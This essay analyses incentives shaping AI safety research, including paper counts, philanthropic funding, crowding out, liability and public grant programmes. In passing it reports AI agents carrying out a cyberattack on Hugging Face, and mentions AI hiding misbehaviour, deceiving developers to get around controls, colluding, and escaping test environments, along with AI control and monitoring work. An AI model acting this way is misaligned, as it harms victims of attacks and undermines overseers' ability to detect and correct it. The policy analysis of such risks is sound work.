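A count also treats minor and major papers as equal. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seem to omit the paper in which OpenAI described the training method behind ChatGPT. That paper had about 13,000 citations, while OpenAI's papers in the sample had fewer than 18,000 combined. Its omission hardly changes a count of 1,178 papers, even though it changed the whole industry. Paper counts also don't measure how much work went into each paper. A student might write a jailbreak paper in two months, while a company might spend a year and millions of dollars of computing on a single study of deception.

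Counts of conference papers understate how much work is done on philosophical problems, because much of it never becomes a paper. Wei Dai's argument about hidden problems and Wentworth's streetlight argument, for example, were both forum posts. Agent foundations in particular has long relied on online forums and reports from small institutes. Counting forum posts would have its own problems, since anyone can write one and nobody has to review it.

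Counts of papers can't show why researchers chose their topics either. A researcher might choose interpretability because they fear deceptive AI, expect reviewers to like it, or hope for a job at Anthropic, and the paper would look the same in each case. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that regulation, profit, easily identified harms, quick progress and industry's influence on universities all help explain what gets studied, but they say their list relies heavily on their own perception.

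The cancer research described earlier was more convincing about motive because it compared diseases that differed in how soon a trial could show results. A similar comparison may be possible in AI safety. If the number of papers on a topic jumped soon after someone published an easy benchmark for it, while the number on similar topics without a benchmark stayed flat, that would be much better evidence that researchers choose topics where they can get results quickly.

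## The claim that money and prestige favour distant risks

Many critics of the AI industry think that money and prestige already draw too much attention to distant risks. If they are right, incentives distort safety work in the opposite direction from the one that people like Wei Dai and John Wentworth worry about.

The case for this claim is strong. A company that warns that its technology could end the world is also telling customers and investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. The warning poses little risk to the company's business, because rules for machines that nobody has built yet wouldn't reduce this year's sales. Legislators who spend their time on extinction have less time for biased hiring software. Wealthy donors who fear extinction also pay for institutes, courses and fellowships. The people trained through these become the experts whom journalists and ministers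 call, which attracts more students and donors.

This claim relies on three proposed incentives: company publicity, philanthropic funding and prestige among researchers. Any one of them could be real without the other two, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Company publicity

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, argues that worrying about superintelligence suits a company because it does not threaten its business model. Profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it escapes control. A company can therefore look responsible by doing safety research while avoiding blame for more immediate harms, such as emotional manipulation of its users.

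Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres make a harsher charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). According to the abstract on the website of DAIR, Gebru's research institute, much of the drive to build AGI rests on ideas rooted in eugenics, and the people behind it use the language of safety to evade accountability for harm to marginalised groups. We can't tell from an idea's history whether it is true or who profits from it today, so the charge about accountability needs separate evidence.

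Companies' safety policies provide some evidence for this claim. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro argue that the AI safety field has used political and financial influence to draw attention away from present harms. They point out that the leading developers' policies mostly cover weapons, hacking and loss of control. Under these policies, a company has to act if its model becomes too good at helping people make biological weapons. Most companies set no such threshold for a model that puts Black users at a disadvantage in housing or employment, though Nvidia and Cohere do cover discrimination.

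Strauss and colleagues see the same pattern in companies' risk disclosures, which are nearly always about malicious users and hardly ever about harm from ordinary, profitable use. Their example is Character.AI, which faces lawsuits alleging that its chatbots encouraged teenagers to self-harm. Meta later loosened its own rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its bots.

The pattern may have other causes. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in many countries, whereas companies writing their first safety policies had few laws on dangerous AI capabilities to rely on. The policies are also more than publicity, since OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold helped bring about a pause in 2026. Frightening people could also hurt a company by encouraging the sort of backlash and regulation that Anthropic warned its investors about. Loi and colleagues don't measure whether talk of catastrophe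 wins customers or investment, and a company might well sell more by calling its products harmless.

Their argument also has the awkward implication that we should expect companies to talk about the danger of a loss of control but neglect research that would prevent it. If a loss of control has no financial consequences for a company, the company has no financial reason to pay for that research.

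### Philanthropic money

The evidence on funding is better, although some of the figures are shaky. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch attributes to Open Philanthropy comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, not from the funder's accounts. Longterm Wiki, an online reference, says the estimate covers 2017 to 2024 and is about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy gave away. The estimate averages a little over $40 million a year.

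Giving has since grown enormously. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a compilation on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes these figures for AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The 2026 amounts are only expected, and some money in the compilation may be counted twice because funders sometimes give through each other. But if the figures are roughly right, these three funders will give about three and a half times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Coefficient Giving alone gave more in 2025 than the LessWrong estimate for the previous eight years combined.

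In a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that a group of current and former billionaires, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, has put tens of billions of dollars into the ideologies the paper criticises. This much larger figure is less useful because the Institute links the money to the creation of AGI, and money for building AI faster can't count as evidence that donors spend too much on making it safe.

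To show that donors favour distant risks, we would also need a total for research on present AI harms, counted in the same way. Such research does have donors. For example, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the study by Strauss and colleagues. Even a complete comparison would not show whether $1 billion is too much, because that depends on how likely and how preventable a catastrophe is.

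Loi and colleagues think donors get that estimate wrong. On their account, longtermists multiply a small, subjective probability of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, and the result outweighs any present injustice. They add that such calculations favour dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat to everyone, but that chain of events is hard to model. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how common this bias is. Their objection to some longtermist arguments is reasonable, but a donor can worry about AI catastrophe without counting future generations. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of a disaster that kills over a million people by 2030 has reason enough to spend money on preventing it.

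The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also still supports present needs. GiveWell, which recommends charities that help very poor people, says that Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026. This is evidence against the charge that such donors don't care about people alive today, but the money doesn't address present harms from AI, such as biased hiring programs.

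Grants motivated by distant risks also tend to fund fairly practical work. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* describes a grant of $28.7 million over three years to expand a non-profit's technical research team, start a fellowship and support work on governance. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* describes $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that works on standards and the governance of computing power. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* describes about $1 million for a programme that teaches machine-learning engineering. These are only three of more than 2,600 grants, but none pays mainly for the kind of philosophy that Dai considers neglected.

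Grants can influence politics too. Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access to an important office, but not that Katz changed Heinrich's priorities or that Heinrich paid less attention to present harms.

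The concentration of this money may matter as much as the amount. Coefficient Giving accounts for over 60% of what the three funders expect to give in 2026. If its staff don't recognise a problem, researchers have few other places to ask for money on that scale. So even a dominant funder that cares about distant risks can leave some of them neglected.

### Prestige among researchers

Concern about AI catastrophe has gained some prestigious supporters. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) notes that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It also discusses a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about doomsday, and a *Washington Post* article about elite universities becoming "fixated on the AI apocalypse".

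Silva and Oduro give an example of how a famous scientist can influence the way others rank risks. When *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton about the dangers that Gebru had described in a paper on language models, he answered that the possibility of digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He may have been right, but a young researcher could also conclude from such an answer that serious people work on the threat of replacement.

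Distant risks may also get attention because they make good stories. One expert interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that the vivid thought experiments in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. This view is almost the reverse of Dai's complaint. An AI that takes over the world is easier to picture than one that reasons badly about ethics, although both are usually classed as long-term problems.

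Strauss and colleagues argue that alignment research and model testing grew out of philosophical ideas about existential risk, which spread through AI companies and then reached universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. But the origin of a research topic doesn't determine why people work on it now. A paper on RLHF, for example, could reflect fear of extinction, a wish to sell more subscriptions, or both. The critics can count such a paper as evidence of too much concern for distant risks, while Delaney and colleagues can explain it by commercial incentives.

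In Silva's data, the number of ethics papers at ten conferences rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, or from 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers. If prestige were pulling researchers away from present harms, one might expect this work to have shrunk. But safety papers grew much faster and overtook ethics papers in 2025, and at the machine-learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. Paper counts also can't rule out that ethics research would have grown more if safety had been less fashionable.

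### Why separate communities don't prove distraction

Safety and ethics researchers seem to form separate groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that 83.1% of collaborations are within one group or the other.

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and used a language model to remove those that were mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then labelled each author by the keywords in their papers. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking co-authors, and calculated how many links joined people in the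 same group.

The 83.1% is hard to interpret because it seems to depend on how Roytburg and Miller assigned people with mixed records to the safety or ethics side. These people made up 51% of the authors in the network, and any link between the groups must involve at least one of them. Someone who has written only safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers, because that paper would have to be both.

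Co-authors also share their paper's keywords, which pushes them towards the same label. Some of the apparent separation would therefore occur even if researchers ignored the boundary when choosing collaborators. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this also breaks the connection between labels and shared papers, so it can't correct for this effect.

They also measured how often two researchers were connected by a chain of co-authors within five steps. Of the pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

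Even if safety and ethics researchers are almost completely separate groups, that doesn't show that one takes attention from the other. Heart surgeons and dermatologists rarely write papers together, but this isn't evidence that heart research takes money from skin research. A new safety grant may take nothing from ethics researchers if the two groups have different funders, but it may hurt them a lot if they compete for the same university posts. The network of co-authors could look identical in both cases, and Roytburg and Miller explicitly leave the distraction argument unsettled.

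### What headlines about extinction do to readers

An experiment is a better test of distraction because researchers can control what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

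Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years and how large their impact would be.

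| Average change after existential headlines | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

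Only the two increases for catastrophe and the 0.18 increase for immediate harms were statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the exception to the overall pattern and is what the distraction claim predicts, but it narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true change in that experiment between −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

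In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. If companies hoped that talk of extinction would distract the public from bias and misinformation, it had not done so by mid-2024.

The experiments measured how people felt just after reading five short items, so they don't show what years of such coverage would do. More importantly, a participant can give both kinds of risk a score of 8, but a foundation can't spend the same $10 million on both. Research budgets, university posts and parliamentary time are limited too, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't test how people divide any of these. Their results are evidence against distraction among newspaper readers, but they leave open whether it happens among the people who set budgets.

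*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The committee didn't dismiss catastrophic risks altogether, which suggests that at least some legislators can consider both immediate and catastrophic risks.

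### Talking about a risk and working on it

Incentives can favour talking about distant risks, through interviews, open letters and announcements of new teams, while discouraging work on them. That work requires assigning researchers and computing power for years and may produce no results.

Suppose a company spends $1 million on a report about the danger of extinction. The publicity makes hiring easier, which is worth $3 million to the company a year later. At a yearly discount factor of 0.8, that is worth $2.4 million today, for a gain of $1.4 million. The hypothetical theoretical project from earlier, where the company captured only 1% of the benefit, would lose it about $19.5 million. So the same impatient company would publish the report and turn down the research. Its managers could do this while sincerely believing every word of the report.

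OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest real example. OpenAI got a great deal of attention for announcing the team, then reportedly gave it far less computing power than its members expected. Academic conferences show a similar gap. Silva and Oduro were surprised by how few safety papers dealt mainly with catastrophic risks, given how prominent catastrophe is in the field's public statements.

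This distinction fits companies better than donors. Coefficient Giving pays for research, so concern about distant risks produces more than talk. But if donors mostly renew grants that produce visible progress, as Wentworth argues, a rich funder can increase total safety work while leaving the least measurable problems almost as neglected as before. Some work is also cheap enough for a company to treat much like talk, as with Anthropic's early measures on model welfare.

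Both accounts predict that companies will neglect some present harms, such as people losing skills by relying on chatbots. A critic of longtermism would say that fear of extinction has distracted companies from this harm, while someone who blames commercial incentives would say that companies neglect it because it falls on users. We therefore couldn't tell which explanation is right from more evidence that few researchers study such harms.

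### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Records of how research changes when funding changes would be much more informative. Suppose a computer science department has four doctoral students working on fairness and one on catastrophic risk, and then receives a large safety grant. If it ends up with five students on catastrophic risk and still has four on fairness, the grant has added research. If only two remain on fairness, the grant has probably displaced some. Researchers could compare many departments that received such grants with similar ones that narrowly missed them. They could also study sudden losses of funding, such as the one after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

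Comparing companies' public warnings with their internal budgets would help show whether the warnings are more than publicity. They are if the companies that warn most about extinction also spend the most on slow, theoretical research. If spending stays flat as the warnings multiply, those companies probably find it easier to talk about the risk than to work on it. Outsiders can't make this comparison while companies keep those budgets secret.

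A modified version of Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could test the distraction claim more directly. Researchers could recruit grant officers and legislative staff, show some of them articles about extinction, and ask everyone to divide $10 million among projects on biased hiring software, practical engineering on loss of control, and theoretical work on moral uncertainty. If the articles moved money from hiring software to both kinds of work on distant risks, the critics would have good evidence for their claim. If the money went only to the engineering, talk about distant risks would be drawing funds from work on present harms without helping the theoretical work.

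## What this means for dividing safety effort

Funders of safety research have to guess what companies would do without their grants. If a company was going to pay for a project anyway, a grant for the same project may mostly save the company money. Delaney and colleagues warn funders about duplicating companies' work and suggest backing different approaches, so that people still have some protection if the companies' methods fail.

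### When outside money replaces company money

Crowding out happens when outside money for a line of work leads companies to spend less of their own on it. Suppose companies cut their spending on jailbreak defences by 80 cents for every dollar a foundation gives to academics who work on them. The foundation's dollar then adds only 20 cents to total spending on those defences. If companies would never fund research on moral uncertainty, a dollar given to that research adds a full dollar. The jailbreak research would therefore have to be five times as useful per dollar for the two grants to do equal good.

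| Company cut for each outside dollar | Work the dollar adds | How many times as useful the work must be |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | 1 |
| 50 cents | $0.50 | 2 |
| 80 cents | $0.20 | 5 |
| 95 cents | $0.05 | 20 |

If the company spends the 80 cents it saved on another safety problem, the foundation has in effect paid for that problem instead. If the company spends the money on developing AI faster, the grant could do harm. For example, if a dollar of faster development does half as much harm as a dollar of research on moral uncertainty does good, the jailbreak research must be seven times as useful as the moral uncertainty research, instead of five.

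The 80% is invented, and the true figure surely differs between topics. To measure it, researchers would need companies' internal budgets, broken down by topic. They could check whether companies cut staff and computing on topics that received a large outside grant, compared with similar topics that narrowly missed one. They could also check whether companies spent more on a topic after an outside funder collapsed. Published papers would be a poor substitute for budgets, because companies keep much of their research secret.

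Outside money might even lead companies to spend more. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues found that academics and non-profits were exploring AI control while the three leading companies had published no papers on it. Companies have since adopted some control methods. They might have done so anyway once they had agents to monitor, but it's easier to adopt a method that others have already developed.

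At least one public funder has cancelled a project because it expected industry to do the work. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop machine-learning systems that could use the programme's mathematical safety tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted to fund now seemed likely to arrive soon "by default". He already thought he would probably reject every applicant, and he agreed when a colleague suggested stopping the competition immediately. ARIA spent the money on the tools instead. This case doesn't tell us how much company spending a grant displaces.

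### Predicting what companies will fund

Funders often have to make this prediction years in advance. In 2020 the computer scientist Andrew Critch scored ten research areas out of 10 on how much they would help prevent an existential catastrophe. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows eight of the areas.

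| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Training multiple agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
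| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected companies to do whatever safety work they needed in order to sell products. They would work on robustness because they can't sell a system that breaks whenever conditions change, and on interpretability because it would help their engineers work faster. He thought side effects would stay neglected, partly because it is hard to punish harm legally when no single party is responsible.

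Critch's forecasts look fairly good so far. In Silva's data, conference research on interpretability grew enormously between 2020 and 2025, while agent foundations hardly grew. But many companies can enter a research area and still neglect its safety problems. Companies now run large groups of agents, yet multi-agent safety is a tiny part of the research Silva counted. Critch had expected companies to use multi-agent training mainly to deploy fleets of machines, so he rated it low for helpfulness.

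The most neglected area isn't necessarily the best one to fund. Multiplying Critch's helpfulness scores by his scores for neglect in 2030 gives agent foundations 21, group decisions 28 and accountability 40. Critch doesn't do this calculation himself, and it is crude arithmetic on one person's guesses. Someone who rated agent foundations twice as helpful as he did would rank it first.

### Whether preventing small failures helps

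Since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, some effective altruists have argued that much safety work has little effect in the long run, because two equilibria cancel it out. In the commercial equilibrium, a company spends money on safety until another dollar spent on safety would earn no more than a dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If outsiders do some of the safety work, they crowd out close to the same amount of the company's own, and the company spends the savings on capabilities.

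In the other equilibrium, visible failures alarm companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work and stricter rules. Failures then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort declines. Extra work on preventing visible failures is therefore largely offset, because others respond less. Similarly, if you bring an electric heater into a room with a thermostat, the central heating comes on less often and the room ends up only slightly warmer.

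If this is right, preventing small failures may achieve little. Suppose outside researchers find a way to prevent ten break-ins by AI agents a year, and that each break-in normally prompts companies to do enough safety work to prevent k others. If the number of break-ins falls by x, companies relax and allow k × x of them to return. So

x = 10 − kx, which gives x = 10 / (1 + k).

If k is 4, companies undo 80% of the research's effect, and it ends up preventing only two break-ins a year. If k is 0.5, it prevents nearly seven. The research achieves almost nothing only if companies respond very strongly to each failure.

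There is some evidence that companies respond to visible failures, since OpenAI and Anthropic both shifted resources to safety or security after the breaches of 2026. But the response can be slow and uneven. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) called the Hugging Face attack a turning point because it was the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack meant. Companies may also fix only the symptom. An AI that learns to hide its misbehaviour produces fewer visible failures, so people would relax when they should worry more.

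In a more extreme version of the argument, preventing small failures can be harmful, because a bad enough scare might lead governments to agree on a treaty. Suppose a break-in would do $50 million of damage but raise the chance of a treaty by a tenth of a percentage point. If the treaty would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, the break-in has an expected benefit of $100 million, so preventing it looks like a mistake. If the break-in would raise the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected benefit is $10 million, and preventing it is right. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, whereas the damage is fairly certain and falls on people who never agreed to it. A small failure may also have been small only by luck, and could have done much more damage.

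Wei Dai's case against work on visible problems reaches a similar conclusion, but he worries that solving a problem gives leaders one less reason to wait. The thermostat argument, by contrast, is about people who are no longer afraid, so governments can partly answer it by making companies report the failures they catch. If a company has to report that it stopped an agent from escaping a test environment, officials get the warning without anyone outside the company being harmed.

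The argument is more convincing as advice about what else to fund. Research on how to verify a treaty, or on alignment methods that won't be useful for years, hardly changes the number of visible failures today, so companies won't offset it by doing less safety work themselves. Adjusting safety work in response to visible failures will also stop working once AI systems are capable of taking control from people, because companies may have no chance to respond to a failure on that scale. They need good controls before then, and waiting is risky because nobody knows when that point will come.

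### Free academics and directed teams

After choosing a problem, a funder has to decide who should work on it. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) compares universities, where scientists choose their own projects, with companies, where managers choose. Scientists value this freedom, so universities can pay them less, but the scientists may switch to projects they find more interesting. The paper cites a study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which suggests they would give up roughly 20% to 30% of their salary for this freedom.

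Suppose an academic costs $100,000 a year and would choose the most useful task 60% of the time. A company researcher costs $200,000 a year and does that task whenever a manager asks. The table shows the expected gain from each after subtracting what they cost.

| Expected value of a year on the useful task | Free academic | Directed company researcher |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
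| $180,000 | $8,000 | −$20,000 |

In the model, direction is worth paying for when

p × V > z,

where p is the chance that the task succeeds, V is the value of success, and z is the extra pay a scientist would want for doing a task they were sure to dislike. In this example z is $250,000.

Success early in a long line of research is worth little because every later stage still has to work. Aghion and colleagues imagine a $10 billion drug that needs ten successful stages. If the first stage succeeds but the other nine have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, the first success is worth about $10 million. Near the end, almost the whole $10 billion depends on the next experiment, and a few researchers' salaries hardly matter. So in the model, early research belongs in universities and late research in companies.

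Moving research to a company too soon can make it less likely to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, a project has eight stages, and it does best if academics handle the first three. It then has a 7.8% chance of success. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company hires only about two expensive scientists for the second. (The example assumes academics cost nothing, which exaggerates the difference.)

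Companies may also ignore promising side branches of research. A manager whose idea could lead to a product in two steps has little reason to pay someone to explore a branch that needs five, even if that branch could prove more valuable. Academics who choose their own projects would probably explore both. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, in which only one changed its main line of business. They don't consider this a sharp test of their theory.

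If the model holds for AI safety, academics should be free to work on agent foundations and moral uncertainty, where nobody knows which approach will succeed. Directed teams suit work that is nearly ready to use, such as getting a monitoring system to alert staff before an agent escapes.

But the model assumes that a company can keep all the profit from an idea. If the $1 million task mainly protects outsiders and the company captures only 5% of the value, the task is worth $50,000 to the company but costs it $200,000. The work needs direction, but no company will pay for it. A government institute or a non-profit can do this work by running its own directed team.

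| Example of safety work | Who could do it | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a company's agents from escaping | A directed team at the company | The company |
| Testing whether chatbots make users more callous | A directed team outside the companies | Governments or donors |
| Finding out whether rival companies' agents collude | An independent laboratory with access to both companies' agents | Governments or a charge on the companies |
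| Working out how an AI should act under moral uncertainty | Academics who choose their own approach | Universities or donors |

Academics are also less free than the model assumes, since a doctoral student who needs papers and a job will often prefer a problem with a benchmark. Aghion and colleagues suggest adding weak incentives, such as small prizes, which would attract scientists who only slightly prefer another topic while letting the rest continue the work they care about. A small prize for research on multi-agent safety might attract someone who already studies games between AI agents. It probably wouldn't attract many biologists, since Myers found that scientists want to be paid a lot to change topics. Longer grants would also help, if the findings about HHMI's biologists apply to AI.

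### Paying others to do the work

Public programmes are tiny compared with AI companies. The British government's AI Security Institute launched a fund of over £15 million for alignment research in July 2025, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about £450,000 per project. At its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in the value of the whole fund in about five hours.

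The government also promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. But according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Someone planning ten years of research on a philosophical problem can hardly depend on funding this uncertain.

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the fund, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support it. If OpenAI took its contribution from its own alignment budget, the grant added less research than it appears to have. The grant could still be an improvement, because the recipients can test assumptions that OpenAI's staff share. A vice-president of OpenAI gave much the same reason for it.

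Some alignment research mainly makes products better, so public money for it could subsidise those products. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments and other public-interest funders to choose alignment work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse. This advice rules out some grants, but it doesn't settle cases like RLHF, which both improved products and reduced accidents or misuse.

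Public funders can also come to favour quick results. ARIA's £59 million programme originally aimed to show that mathematical guarantees could make powerful AI safe to use, and to build support for releasing such AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on such a restriction has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The programme invites teams to build secure software in eight-week sprints. Dalrymple's reasons for the change were that AI might change society sooner than he had expected, and that information technology gives faster feedback than other fields.

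This could be a wise change, and ARIA still funds long-term theory. But the programme ends in late 2027, and some of its money has moved towards security software, which already has a market. Evidently, a funder with no product to sell can feel some of the same pressures as a company. Philanthropists have far more money and could promise support for ten years or more. Coefficient Giving alone expects to give $1 billion in 2026.

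### Changing what pays a company

Governments can instead make it profitable for companies to do the neglected work themselves. Liability does this by raising the share of the benefit that the company captures. Suppose fraudsters with cloned voices steal $50 million a year, and the company that sells the software could prevent half of this for $5 million. If the company owes victims nothing, preventing the fraud saves it nothing, but if it has to repay 40% of their losses, it saves $10 million a year, which is more than the prevention costs.

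Liability is much less effective at preventing the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $100 trillion of damage, and if the disaster would destroy the company anyway, the threat of a lawsuit adds almost no incentive to prevent it. Liability may also discourage a company from looking for flaws it can't yet fix. It works best for harms that are large enough to matter to the company, small enough for it to pay for, and clear enough to prove in court.

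The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, shows how much a liability law can leave out. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so people can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damaged property or lost data. They can't claim for purely financial losses, so a grandmother who sent her savings to a fraudster would need some other law. The directive also doesn't cover a man whose chatbot slowly changes his values without making him ill. Most claims expire ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, which weakens the incentive to prevent harms that appear very late.

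Audits help with problems that buyers and courts can't see. Auditors have an incentive to be lenient if the company they audit chooses and pays them, but a regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company. Audits also need an agreed standard. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but can't certify that a model reasons well about ethics when people don't agree on what that means.

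The penalties must also be large enough to matter. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. These include some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed, so the law helps preserve the warnings that accidents provide, without the damage. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earns in eight minutes.

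The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion, while the company might lose roughly $8 billion of revenue if a delay made it miss a quarter's growth. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

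Neither law tells companies how much to spend on safety. If a law did set a minimum, a company could meet it by counting work it already does, such as making a chatbot more polite. Even a real increase in safety spending may help less than expected, since the companies in Gan's model respond by racing faster.

Charging AI companies a share of their revenue to fund outside research would avoid the argument over what counts as safety. At 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic would pay about $68 million a year, nearly twice the Alignment Project's first round. But the charge would not change the companies' own incentives, and somebody would still have to spend the money well.

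Grants and rules are more useful together. Critch argues that governments find it much easier to demand something from companies once researchers have shown that it's possible. A company can plausibly call a demand unreasonable if the necessary methods are ten years away, but it has less of an excuse if they already exist. So a funder could pay for an honesty test that no company wants to develop, and a regulator could later require companies to use it. When the solution is already known, as with keeping test environments secure, governments can go straight to rules.

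### Reasons to doubt the neglected work

Some problems are neglected because the people who know them best have given up. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year. Critch had estimated in 2020 that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI.

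MIRI's decision is evidence that agent foundations is hard to make progress on, but it also left the subject more neglected. In the simple model from earlier, where returns grow with the logarithm of effort, halving the effort doubles the value of the next dollar. If MIRI really did half the work and nobody replaced it, a funder should find the subject less worth funding than before only if the decision more than halves their estimate of its tractability. MIRI also objected that the research was too slow, but it would become worth doing again if policy work slows AI down.

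Outsiders also lack access to the models they need to study. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the major American universities in their study. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a shift in safety research from universities to companies and well-resourced non-profits. The lack of access is a good reason not to ask academics to study how training changes the latest model. It is a weaker reason not to fund their work on interpretability, which Delaney and colleagues think suits academics because much of it doesn't require the largest models. It is an even weaker reason not to fund their work on moral uncertainty.

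Funders can also buy or negotiate access to computing power and models. The Alignment Project offers its researchers computing credits, and the AI Security Institute says its staff get priority access to leading models. Governments could legally require AI companies to provide such access, which would help some projects more than a larger grant.

If very capable AI arrives in 2027, a project that needs five years will finish too late for the most important decisions. But the date is uncertain, so a funder should multiply the project's value by the chance that there will be enough time. If a five-year project would do four times as much good as a one-year project, it's the better choice as long as the chance of having five years is above 25%. Someone who trusts the earliest forecasts should therefore fund much less theory than someone who expects AI to outperform professionals around 2050,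 but might still fund some because theory would be especially useful if governments slowed development.

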